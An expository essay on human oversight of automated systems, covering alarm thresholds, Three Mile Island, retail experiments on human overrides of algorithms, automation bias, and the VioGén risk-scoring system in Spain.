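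Three researchers from the British grocery study have since built a machine-learning model from a much larger dataset of more than 1.3 million stock-audit observations at six grocers (Cardiff University, 2026). According to the university, the model correctly identifies record errors about nine times out of ten and flags over 80% of cases of "phantom" stock before they cause significant losses. If the first figure means that nine in ten of the flagged records are wrong, it is less impressive than it sounds, because more than 60% of records are wrong to begin with and a program that flagged every product would be right about six times out of ten.

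### An alarm turns a reading into one bit

The frequency of errors matters even more when they are rare. Alarms usually monitor for rare events, and they give the overseer very little information about what they have measured.

A hospital monitor measures a patient's pulse continuously, but its alarm is either on or off. Suppose it sounds above 130 beats a minute. A steady pulse of 72 and a climbing pulse of 129 both leave it silent, while 131 and 180 set off the same sound. A nurse down the corridor gets one bit of information, on or off, from a device that has the full reading. If she does not know that the threshold is 130, she cannot be sure what the alarm means.

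Suppose an alarm watches a machine that develops a fault in 1 of every 1,000 periods. The alarm sounds in 99% of the periods with a fault and in 2% of those without one. Over 100,000 periods, it detects 99 of the 100 faults and gives 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 normal periods. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 4.7%.

When the alarm sounds, the chance of a fault rises from 0.1% to 4.7%. An operator who took the 99% detection rate to be the chance that an alarm is real would overestimate that chance by a factor of 21. Silence is even more informative, because only one in about 98,000 silent periods contains a fault.

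Engineers and psychologists analyse alarms with signal detection theory, which measures accuracy separately from bias (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*). An alarm's accuracy is how well it distinguishes faults from normal running, and its bias is how readily it sounds. Moving the threshold at which it sounds changes the bias but not the accuracy. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width in normal and faulty periods, a stricter threshold could cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%, but the detection rate would drop from 99% to about 90%.

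| Threshold | Faults detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| Strict | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The two alarms use the same sensor and may sound identical, but one is ten times as likely to be right when it goes off. An operator who knows the threshold and how common faults are can work this out. Otherwise she has to learn it from experience, which takes a long time when faults are so rare.

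The standard theory assumes that every period is either faulty or normal. A patient's condition is rarely that clear-cut, and Parasuraman and colleagues developed a "fuzzy" version of the theory for cases that do not fit neatly into either category.

### Setting an alarm for the person who answers it

The best threshold depends on how well the operator can respond to alarms. Suppose that an operator always recognises a fault when she checks for one, but has time for only 500 checks in every 100,000 periods. With the sensitive alarm, she can answer fewer than a quarter of the 2,097 alarms and finds about 24 faults. With the strict alarm, she can answer all 190 and finds 90, almost four times as many, even though the strict alarm misses more faults by itself. If she had time to answer every alarm, the sensitive one would be better, because she would find 99 faults.

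Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached a similar conclusion from a more general model, intended for settings such as automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. In their model, the human and the alarm receive noisy, partly overlapping evidence about the same process. When the alarm sounds, the human may examine the data herself before deciding whether to act.

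Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and operator together, and that designers could improve those results greatly by taking the operator's workload into account. Operators also learn less from checking an alarm when they rely on the same evidence it used, such as a reading from the same faulty sensor.

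*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* measures how far real teams fall short of the ideal. Earlier evidence had shown that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice could help them. Participants in the study decided whether a signal was present, with and without an automated aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The study compares their performance with models that combine the person's judgement and the aid's, with efficiency ranging from perfect to very low. The certainty estimate restores some of the information that a plain alarm discards, but it helps only people who use it.

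### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

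A light in the control room at Three Mile Island misled the operators into believing that a valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. According to the Commission, the light had been added the previous year, after the same valve stuck open, to address an earlier lack of information.

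This was a failure of sensing. The valve had no position indicator, so the control system held no information about its position that the operators lacked. The light tracked a command instead of its result, just as the tea record tracked scans instead of packets. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing indicator among the root causes and calls the command signal an inadequate proxy. The command and the position agree whenever the valve works, so routine operation would have given the operators no reason to distrust the light.

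The operators also misinterpreted an accurate reading. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, because water around the reactor core was turning to steam and pushing other water into the tank. The operators took the rise to mean that the system had plenty of water. Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators cut the flow to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if they had left the pumps running.

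A missing indicator therefore explains only part of the accident. The operators should have recognised from the falling pressure and steady temperature that the reactor was losing water, and the Commission put much of the blame on poor training and confusing procedures. It also criticised the instruments, some of which had gone off their scales. One of its members, Thomas Pigford, argued instead that the instruments had enough range to diagnose the problem, but that the control room displayed only part of that range. In his view, this limited display did more harm than a lack of sensors.

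### More alarms than anyone could read

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," one of them, Craig Faust, told the Commission. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost some of the information. During the design, the plant's architect-engineer had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

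The Commission noted that a break in a large pipe requires a reaction so fast that the equipment must respond by itself, whereas smaller faults may develop slowly enough for people to take charge. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a smaller fault. The operators had over two hours to close a backup valve, but they had to find the relevant facts among all the others.

Shops have a similar problem. Rekik and colleagues collected data that included about 22 million daily records of sales and stock movements from 11 stores. That is roughly 13,000 records per store per day, more than any manager could read, though none is secret.

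A remedy for one source of asymmetry can make another worse. A sensor on the relief valve would have shown its true position, and a display of the full readings would have restored some of the information lost to compression. But both would have given the operators more to read while the alarms were sounding. When messages arrive faster than overseers can read them, a designer has to rank or group them, which compresses the information again and makes the overseers depend on the designer's judgement of what is important.

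Recording everything avoids that choice but helps only after the event. Three Mile Island had a data recorder that the reactor's supplier had installed temporarily for start-up and never removed. It preserved a large amount of information useful for analysing the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the plant, did not require reactors to have one.

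## Do human overrides improve a system's decisions?

An overseer who overrides a system may be acting on information the system lacks. For example, a shop manager may override an ordering program because she has read a council notice that the street will be closed. But she also adds errors, because she may misjudge how many customers the closure will keep away. On average, an override improves the decision only if the benefit of the overseer's private information exceeds the harm from the errors she adds.

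### Combining two forecasts

Suppose the program and the owner each forecast tomorrow's demand. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors are independent, so knowing the program's error on a given day doesn't help predict the owner's. The program's error variance, or average squared error, is 16, so it is typically wrong by about 4 units. The owner's is 48, so she is typically wrong by about 7.

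If the shop gives her forecast a weight of *w* and the program's a weight of 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has an error variance of

16(1 − *w*)² + 48*w*².

| Weight on the owner's forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 0 (program alone) | 16 |
| 1/4 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 16 |
| 1 (full override) | 48 |

The best weight for the owner's forecast is 16/(16 + 48), or one quarter. Her forecast is much less accurate than the program's, but giving it this weight cuts the variance by a quarter because their errors partly cancel. At equal weights, the noise she adds offsets the whole gain, and a full override triples the program's variance.

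The owner can therefore improve on the program's figure even if she isn't the better forecaster, provided she moves it only part of the way towards her own. Replacing it altogether is justified only if she forecasts better than the program in that case.

Her forecast also adds less if her errors resemble the program's, perhaps because both rely on last month's sales. Once the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.58, the best weight on her forecast is zero. If she still assumes the errors are independent and gives her forecast a weight of a quarter, the variance rises to 18, worse than the program alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this mistake, called correlation neglect, in a model of a person who has private information and receives an AI recommendation. In the model, the value of the recommendation depends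 partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

Radiologists made the same mistake, according to a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, reported in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. Unless someone could correct these mistakes, the best arrangement was to assign cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

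### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

Companies find it hard to tell whether overrides help because they can't see what the overridden decisions would have earned. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) addressed this by having a car parts retailer ignore some overrides at random. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could override it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest.

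The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products. The software has little sales data on a growing product, while a merchant may know, for example, that a popular car is reaching the age at which a part wears out. For a mature product, the software has years of sales data and the merchant probably has little to add.

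In most of the robustness checks, the gain from overrides on a growing product was more than twice the loss on a mature or declining one. The overall loss was therefore probably due to how few products were growing. Banning overrides would have improved the average result, but it would also have prevented the most valuable overrides.

The experiment tested only overrides in which a merchant keeps a product that the software would remove, so it does not show how well the merchants would have chosen products to add.

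### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers at a spare-parts chain. For some products, the merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to make the inventory decision. For the others, the algorithm used its own forecast. The merchants' adjustments raised profits by 4.92% on average.

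The researchers also worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. If *ε* is the error in the algorithm's forecast and *η* is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the adjusted forecast's error is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The middle term is the scatter that the adjustments add. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments reduce the variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(*η*), so a merchant with real private information can still make the forecast worse. In the shop, giving the owner a weight of one quarter adds 4 to the variance and removes 8, so the variance falls from 16 to 12.

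Kesavan and colleagues found that the merchants' adjustments at the spare-parts chain added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of nearly 1,770. The average adjustment was only 0.32 units. The merchants were therefore adding information about particular products, not just correcting a forecast that was consistently too high or too low.

Accuracy again improved most clearly for growing products, where the adjustments cut the average squared error by about 60%. They made almost no difference for established products. The top tenth of products by gross margin accounted for about two-thirds of the extra profit, and the top fifth for 97%. Adjustments reduced profits on some low-margin products, yet the merchants changed forecasts for low-margin established products almost as often as for high-margin ones (79% versus 82%).

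A few extreme results account for much of the estimated gain. When the researchers trimmed the most extreme 2% of profits, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its size but remained statistically significant. Accuracy also did not reliably predict profit. Adjustments were worth more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, yet did not measurably improve accuracy in either group.

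The merchants may have done better here than in the 2020 experiment partly because of the stage at which they intervened. When people change a forecast, the algorithm still weighs the costs, which they would have to weigh themselves if they changed the final decision.

Suppose the shop's demand on a certain day is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 100 units. As before, each unit sold earns 2 and each unit left over costs 1. The program orders 80, more than the expected demand of 70, because a missed sale costs more than a leftover unit. The owner then learns that a street market will raise demand by 30.

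| What the owner does | Order | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 157.5 |
| Replaces the order with the demand she expects | 100 | 177.5 |
| Adds 30 to the program's forecast | 110 | 180 |

She uses the same fact either way, but by replacing the order she also discards the program's margin of safety.

This is a plausible explanation of the difference between the experiments, but neither tested it. They concerned different decisions, and neither compared changing the forecast with changing the final decision for the same products. The merchants in 2020 might have done badly for another reason, such as reluctance to give up products they had chosen.

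### Costs that the system leaves out

An override can also help when the system's forecast is perfect, if the system's objective omits something the company cares about. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. A program advised store managers on what to order, and the managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

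The program's advice ignored the cost of handling goods in the store. Suppose ordering a case two days early costs an extra 1 in storage but keeps an employee from having to unpack it on a Saturday, which would cost the store 3 in slower service. The manager who orders early saves the store a net 2, but the program's measure shows a loss of 1. Anyone who judged her by that measure would conclude that she should stop ordering early.

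The researchers inferred the managers' reasons from the pattern of their changes, which depended on features such as a product's shelf space, how uncertain its demand was and how large a case was relative to its average demand. The pattern suggested that managers were allowing for handling costs and for the extra sales that a fuller shelf could bring. Since this was not an experiment, it is weaker evidence about profit than the car-parts studies. A manager may also prefer a quiet Saturday for her own sake, because she is an agent of the supermarket and her interests may differ from the owners'.

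Van Donselaar and colleagues then used the managers' changes to improve the program. They estimated how the changes depended on each product's features and built a method that modifies the program's advice in the same way. The method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. It was inspired by management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers decide sensibly on average but inconsistently. A formula fitted to their past decisions can therefore outperform them by applying their average behavior consistently.

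With such a record of overrides, an overseer can correct a system instead of overriding it every week. But a formula fitted to managers' decisions also copies their consistent mistakes. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers tended to inflate the quantities that an algorithm recommended. They also delayed orders when it recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not. A program trained on these managers' decisions might order too much. To separate useful changes from bad habits, a company needs to know how each change affected profits.

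### Overriding at the wrong times

The managers in that experiment also overrode the algorithm at the wrong times. They departed from its recommendations most when it was precise, and were more likely to comply when it was imprecise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* calls this the "compliance trap". The likely reason is that managers trust themselves when demand is steady and the task looks easy, which is also when an algorithm forecasts well, and turn to the algorithm when demand is hard to predict.

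Alibaba's experience during the pandemic suggests that people do not always have useful private information in an emergency, even though a program trained on normal times has no experience of one. The company's human buyers could traditionally ignore an algorithm's restocking recommendations, and it has been exploring a system in which the recommendations are final. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithms ran out of stock less often than the buyers and also held less stock.

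When Chinese cities locked down, the buyers presumably knew about the lockdowns, but they panicked and ordered too much. This led to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow larger as they pass from shops back to suppliers. The algorithms could limit the problem because they recognised changes in suppliers' behaviour, such as how long they took to deliver and how much of an order they filled. Three of the study's four authors worked for Alibaba, so an independent comparison would be useful.

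Wider discretion over prices can go wrong in a similar way. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, although in theory discretion lets a company use what its managers know about local conditions.

### Sorting good overrides from bad ones

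The best evidence on how to tell good overrides from bad ones comes from Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Its algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor clothing, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. They may have noticed a trend that the sales data don't yet show, but they always choose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) found that these overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

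The researchers ran two experiments in which the company blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the overrides that looked least promising. The researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the human's price and at the algorithm's price. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour because of it.

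The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had wanted to reprice.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, less promising half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
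| Second experiment, less promising half | +14% | −21% | +10.5%, not significant |
| Second experiment, more promising half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure looks large because it starts from a small base; part of that sample was losing money with the overrides in place. The second experiment's estimate of the gain for the less promising half is much smaller and too imprecise to rule out no gain. The loss from blocking the more promising half is easier to distinguish from chance.

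With both halves combined in the second experiment, blocking overrides lowered profit by about 13%, which was not statistically significant. Some managers were adding a good deal of profit and others may have been reducing it, so a company that looked only at this average might wrongly conclude that its managers made little difference.

Uniform discounts help explain the bad overrides. When Zalando blocked overrides, the price of a given product varied more from country to country, so the managers had been removing differences that the algorithm had calculated to be worthwhile. A manager who is right about a trend in one country can still lose money by applying the same discount in eleven others.

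The explanation for the good overrides is less obvious, because we would expect the algorithm to choose the manager's price itself if the software predicts that it will earn a higher margin. Huelden and colleagues point to safety limits, which prevent the algorithm from making large weekly price changes or exceeding a maximum discount. Managers can go beyond those limits, so an override may help even when the manager knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. She has the authority to make a change that the company would not trust the algorithm to make alone. When her judgement and the software's prediction agree, the company has more reason to take the risk.

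Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando could use the predicted margin to block bad overrides and allow good ones. Their results support this, but they compared two groups of overrides and did not run the filter as a policy. Managers might respond to a filter by proposing different prices. The test also lasted only two weeks, which is short for fashion, where a higher price today can leave the company with unsold stock that it has to discount more deeply later.

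### Asking only for what the system lacks

A system can ask people a narrower question from the start instead of filtering out their bad overrides afterward. A person who forecasts demand from scratch has to interpret the sales data, which the algorithm already does well, and then allow for whatever the algorithm has missed. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking only how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it does not use. They call the answer a private information adjustment.

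Suppose the shop owner's reading of the sales data adds an error with a variance of 40, and her estimate of a street closure's effect adds an independent error with a variance of 8. Her direct forecast contains both errors, so its error variance is 48. If she reports only the closure's effect, the program gets an estimate with an error variance of 8 and can interpret the sales data itself.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved in a simplified model that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The advantage grows as people handle the data the algorithm already has less consistently, shrinks as they judge their private information less consistently, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported the model's predictions, although neither group had the experience of a merchant or a store manager.

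People do not seem to separate the two kinds of information by themselves. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they knew anything useful. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

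Suppose the program predicts demand of 100 every day. On a normal day, the program is right and the owner would guess 80. On a day when the street is closed, she knows that demand will be 40. If she always averages the two predictions, she gets 90 on the normal day and 70 on the closure day. She moves too far from the program's prediction on the normal day, when she has no extra information, and not far enough on the closure day, when she knows the answer. A different fixed weight would reduce one error and increase the other.

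Overrides may fail to improve decisions partly because people overrate their own information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts with AI predictions responded too little to the AI, mainly because they were overconfident about their own evidence and less because they distrusted the AI. If the same is true of merchants, showing them their own accuracy may help more than showing them the algorithm's.

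Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm's workings remained hidden. An overseer needs that list to know which of her facts are private. If the owner doesn't know that the program already uses the council's notices, she will cut the order to account for a closure that the program has already allowed for. The second remedy, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, reduced error by 34%.

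Before asking people for adjustments, a company can check whether they have anything to add. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart but a human can. The shop's program might predict the same demand for two Saturdays because its data for them is identical. If the owner regularly predicts more for whichever Saturday turns out busier, she must be using information the program lacks. If her predictions differ but are unrelated to the results, her adjustments only add noise.

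Some businesses have tried building human judgement into the system. van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports on research by Brau and colleagues into combining planners' judgement with forecasting software. A method called integrative judgment learning did better than ordinary adjustments in the laboratory and in most of their field tests. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, found a further benefit in an experiment at a drinks vending machine company. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing once it took their own forecasts into account.

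But asking managers about demand will not reveal a mistake in the program's objective. The supermarket managers who moved orders away from busy days might have agreed with every forecast the program made. If asked how much to adjust the forecast, they could truthfully have said zero, and the cases would still have arrived on a busy Saturday.

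## Why does the power to override often go unused?

The merchants readily overrode their company's software, sometimes too readily. Many other overseers have the right to override but almost never use it, some of them for good reasons.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose. Real authority tends to pass to whoever has the information. A boss who can reverse any decision will usually let a subordinate's decisions stand if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

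In their model, an agent investigates a set of possible projects and recommends one, while the principal makes her own inquiries. With probability *E* she learns what every project is worth, picks the best one for her and earns *B*. Otherwise she depends on the agent, who has learned the facts with probability *e*. His favourite project earns her α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and rises as his preferences come closer to hers. She accepts it because some of the other projects would do her serious harm and she cannot tell which. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect to earn

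*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Being informed is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. Suppose *B* is 100. If the agent learns the facts half the time and α is 0.6, being informed is worth 70. If he learns them 95% of the time and α is 0.9, it is worth only 14.5. A better agent gives her less reason to investigate, and so gains more real authority. Overload and urgency have the same effect because they make it harder for her to investigate.

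In a company, a boss who leaves a subordinate alone loses some control but encourages initiative, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. A fixed program has no initiative to encourage, so a shop owner who approves its orders without checking them only saves time.

An uninformed principal does not always have to defer to the agent. Aghion and Tirole note that when some recommendations would be worse for her than doing nothing, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules those out. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

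### When a check costs more than it saves

Suppose that 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, each error costs 500, and a check finds half of the errors. A check is then worth

0.01 × 500 × 0.5 = 2.50.

If each check takes time worth 4, the overseer should approve everything without checking, because checking 1,000 decisions would take time worth 4,000, prevent losses of only 2,500, and still let half the errors through. Her approval is then no evidence that a decision is right, even though she is neither lazy nor gullible.

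Checking is worthwhile when more than 1.6% of decisions are wrong, but an overseer who never checks may not notice when the error rate rises. If it triples from 1% to 3% without her noticing, a check is worth 7.50, but she will keep approving everything because she still believes the rate is 1%. Occasional random checks would help, though she would need a lot of them. In 200 checks she could expect to find two errors at the old rate and six at the new one.

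The overseer can do better if she knows where errors are likely. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 decisions are of a kind that goes wrong 6% of the time. Checking only those costs 400 and saves 1,500.

These sums assume that the overseer cares about an error as much as the people it harms do, but her own incentives may be quite different. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may avoid overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

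Suppose an overseer thinks a recommendation has a 60% chance of being wrong. If she overrides it and it was right, she has to justify herself, which we can count as a penalty of 10. If she accepts it and it was wrong, she can say she followed the system, so the penalty is only 3. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overriding and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for accepting. She will therefore accept a recommendation she believes is probably wrong, and would override it only if she were at least 77% sure it was wrong. The overseer has useful private information, but her employer has given her a reason not to use it.

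### Automation bias, complacency and lost skill

An overseer who approves everything because checking takes too much effort would start checking if it became easy. Automation bias is harder to correct. It is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and to ignore, or not look for, evidence against it, even when that evidence is readily available. Complacency is a decline in attention to a system that rarely fails. All three produce the same record of approvals, so a reviewer cannot identify the cause from the record alone.

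Experiments can help distinguish misplaced trust from the effort of checking by giving people the contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which the EDPS cites, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Every radiologist had the full image, so the effort of checking cannot easily explain such a drop. Some of their trust was reasonable, however, because the first ten suggestions were all correct.

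Explaining a suggestion does not necessarily help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

In a larger experiment, published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The overseers were also agents of their employers and did what they thought their employers wanted, so automation bias cannot fully explain the result.

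Loss of skill develops more slowly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that plant operators lose their manual skills when a machine does the work, but have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need those skills most. She also noted that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because nobody can follow the computer's calculations in real time and the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

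Evidence of lost skill has since come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

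As overseers lose skill, not checking also becomes more rational. If the overseer in the earlier example comes to find only a quarter of the errors, the value of a check falls from 2.50 to 1.25.

### How much does the overseer contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure an overseer's influence. They ask how uncertain the final action remains once we know what the automated part of the system concluded. If *Y* is the system's recommendation and *Z* is the action taken, the human share is

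*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a guaranteed outcome has none. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action once the recommendation is known, and the denominator is the uncertainty without knowing the recommendation.

Suppose a system recommends "yes" in half of all cases and "no" in the rest, and the overseer is equally likely to follow either.

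| Recommendations the overseer follows | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 100% |

The overseer in the last row ignores the system. The measure records influence, whether good or bad, so she might be a brilliant expert or tossing a coin. It also averages over all cases, so an overseer who rejects one recommendation in 10,000 has a share of about 0.15%, even if that one rejection prevents a disaster.

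Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon. The human and the machine receive different, imperfect evidence about whether an object is a target, and the human makes the final decision. She is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is. If the machine is set to weigh outcomes as she does, her share drops below 20% once it is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. When it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero, so she hardly affects the result despite having full formal authority and no automation bias.

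Her share rises when she and the machine's designers disagree about what matters. If the machine is three times as good as she is, her share climbs from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when she and the designers weigh the two kinds of mistake very differently. She then has reason to reject recommendations that do not reflect her priorities, however accurate the machine is.

The measure has the same value whether the human must approve each attack or can only cancel it, because the model leaves out time pressure. The model also assumes that neither party learns or changes. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives a further demonstration but leaves more complex automation to later work.

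When the share is low, the overseer may still be doing a good job, since following a much better system may be the best thing she can do. But she is a weak safeguard, and blaming her for the result would be unfair. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

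When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of another attack. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains how it worked at the time. An officer recorded whether each of 35 risk indicators was present, and the system added up their weights and assigned one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined how much protection the woman received. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

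Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept VioGén's score in 95% of cases. This has become the best-known fact about the system. Eticas had no access to the system's code or data and took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, but its own web summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and the EDPS both list it among the audit's findings. The figure may no longer be accurate, because the police protocol changed in 2016, in 2019 and again with Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which introduced a new version of the system on 30 June 2025.

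The share of scores that officers kept may also overstate how often they agreed with the system. Suppose they thought 10% of scores were too high and 5% too low. Since they could only raise scores, they would change 5% and keep 95%, even though they disagreed with 15%.

Eticas concludes that officers were deferring to the system, and some probably were. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers had training in gender-based violence and that some relied on the software blindly. Eticas also cites observations that officers relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload, as Aghion and Tirole's account of overload would predict. But an officer who considered each case carefully and found the score reasonable would also have kept it. To distinguish deference from considered agreement, researchers would need to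 know what happened to the women whose scores officers kept and to those whose scores they raised.

Officers may also not have known what a score meant. According to Eticas, the designers of an earlier version set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A "low" score therefore depended on both the danger to the woman and how much protection the police could provide. At the end of 2021, 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels.

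In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). Under the schedule Eticas describes, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days, so a routine review might not have come in time. The case shows how serious the harm can be when a score goes unchallenged, but not how often officers could have improved on the scores. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

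### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. It groups them by whether they concern the technology, the interaction between people and technology, or people's behaviour, and illustrates each with a case.

| Concerns | Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
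| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions |
| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | Wrong suggestions misled radiologists |
| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to England's exams regulator could not change its grading algorithm |
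| Interaction | Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled against an automatic control |
| Interaction | Operators have the means to override | Some Polish job-centre managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations made wrong drug recommendations more persuasive |
| Interaction | Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Doctors lacked time to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
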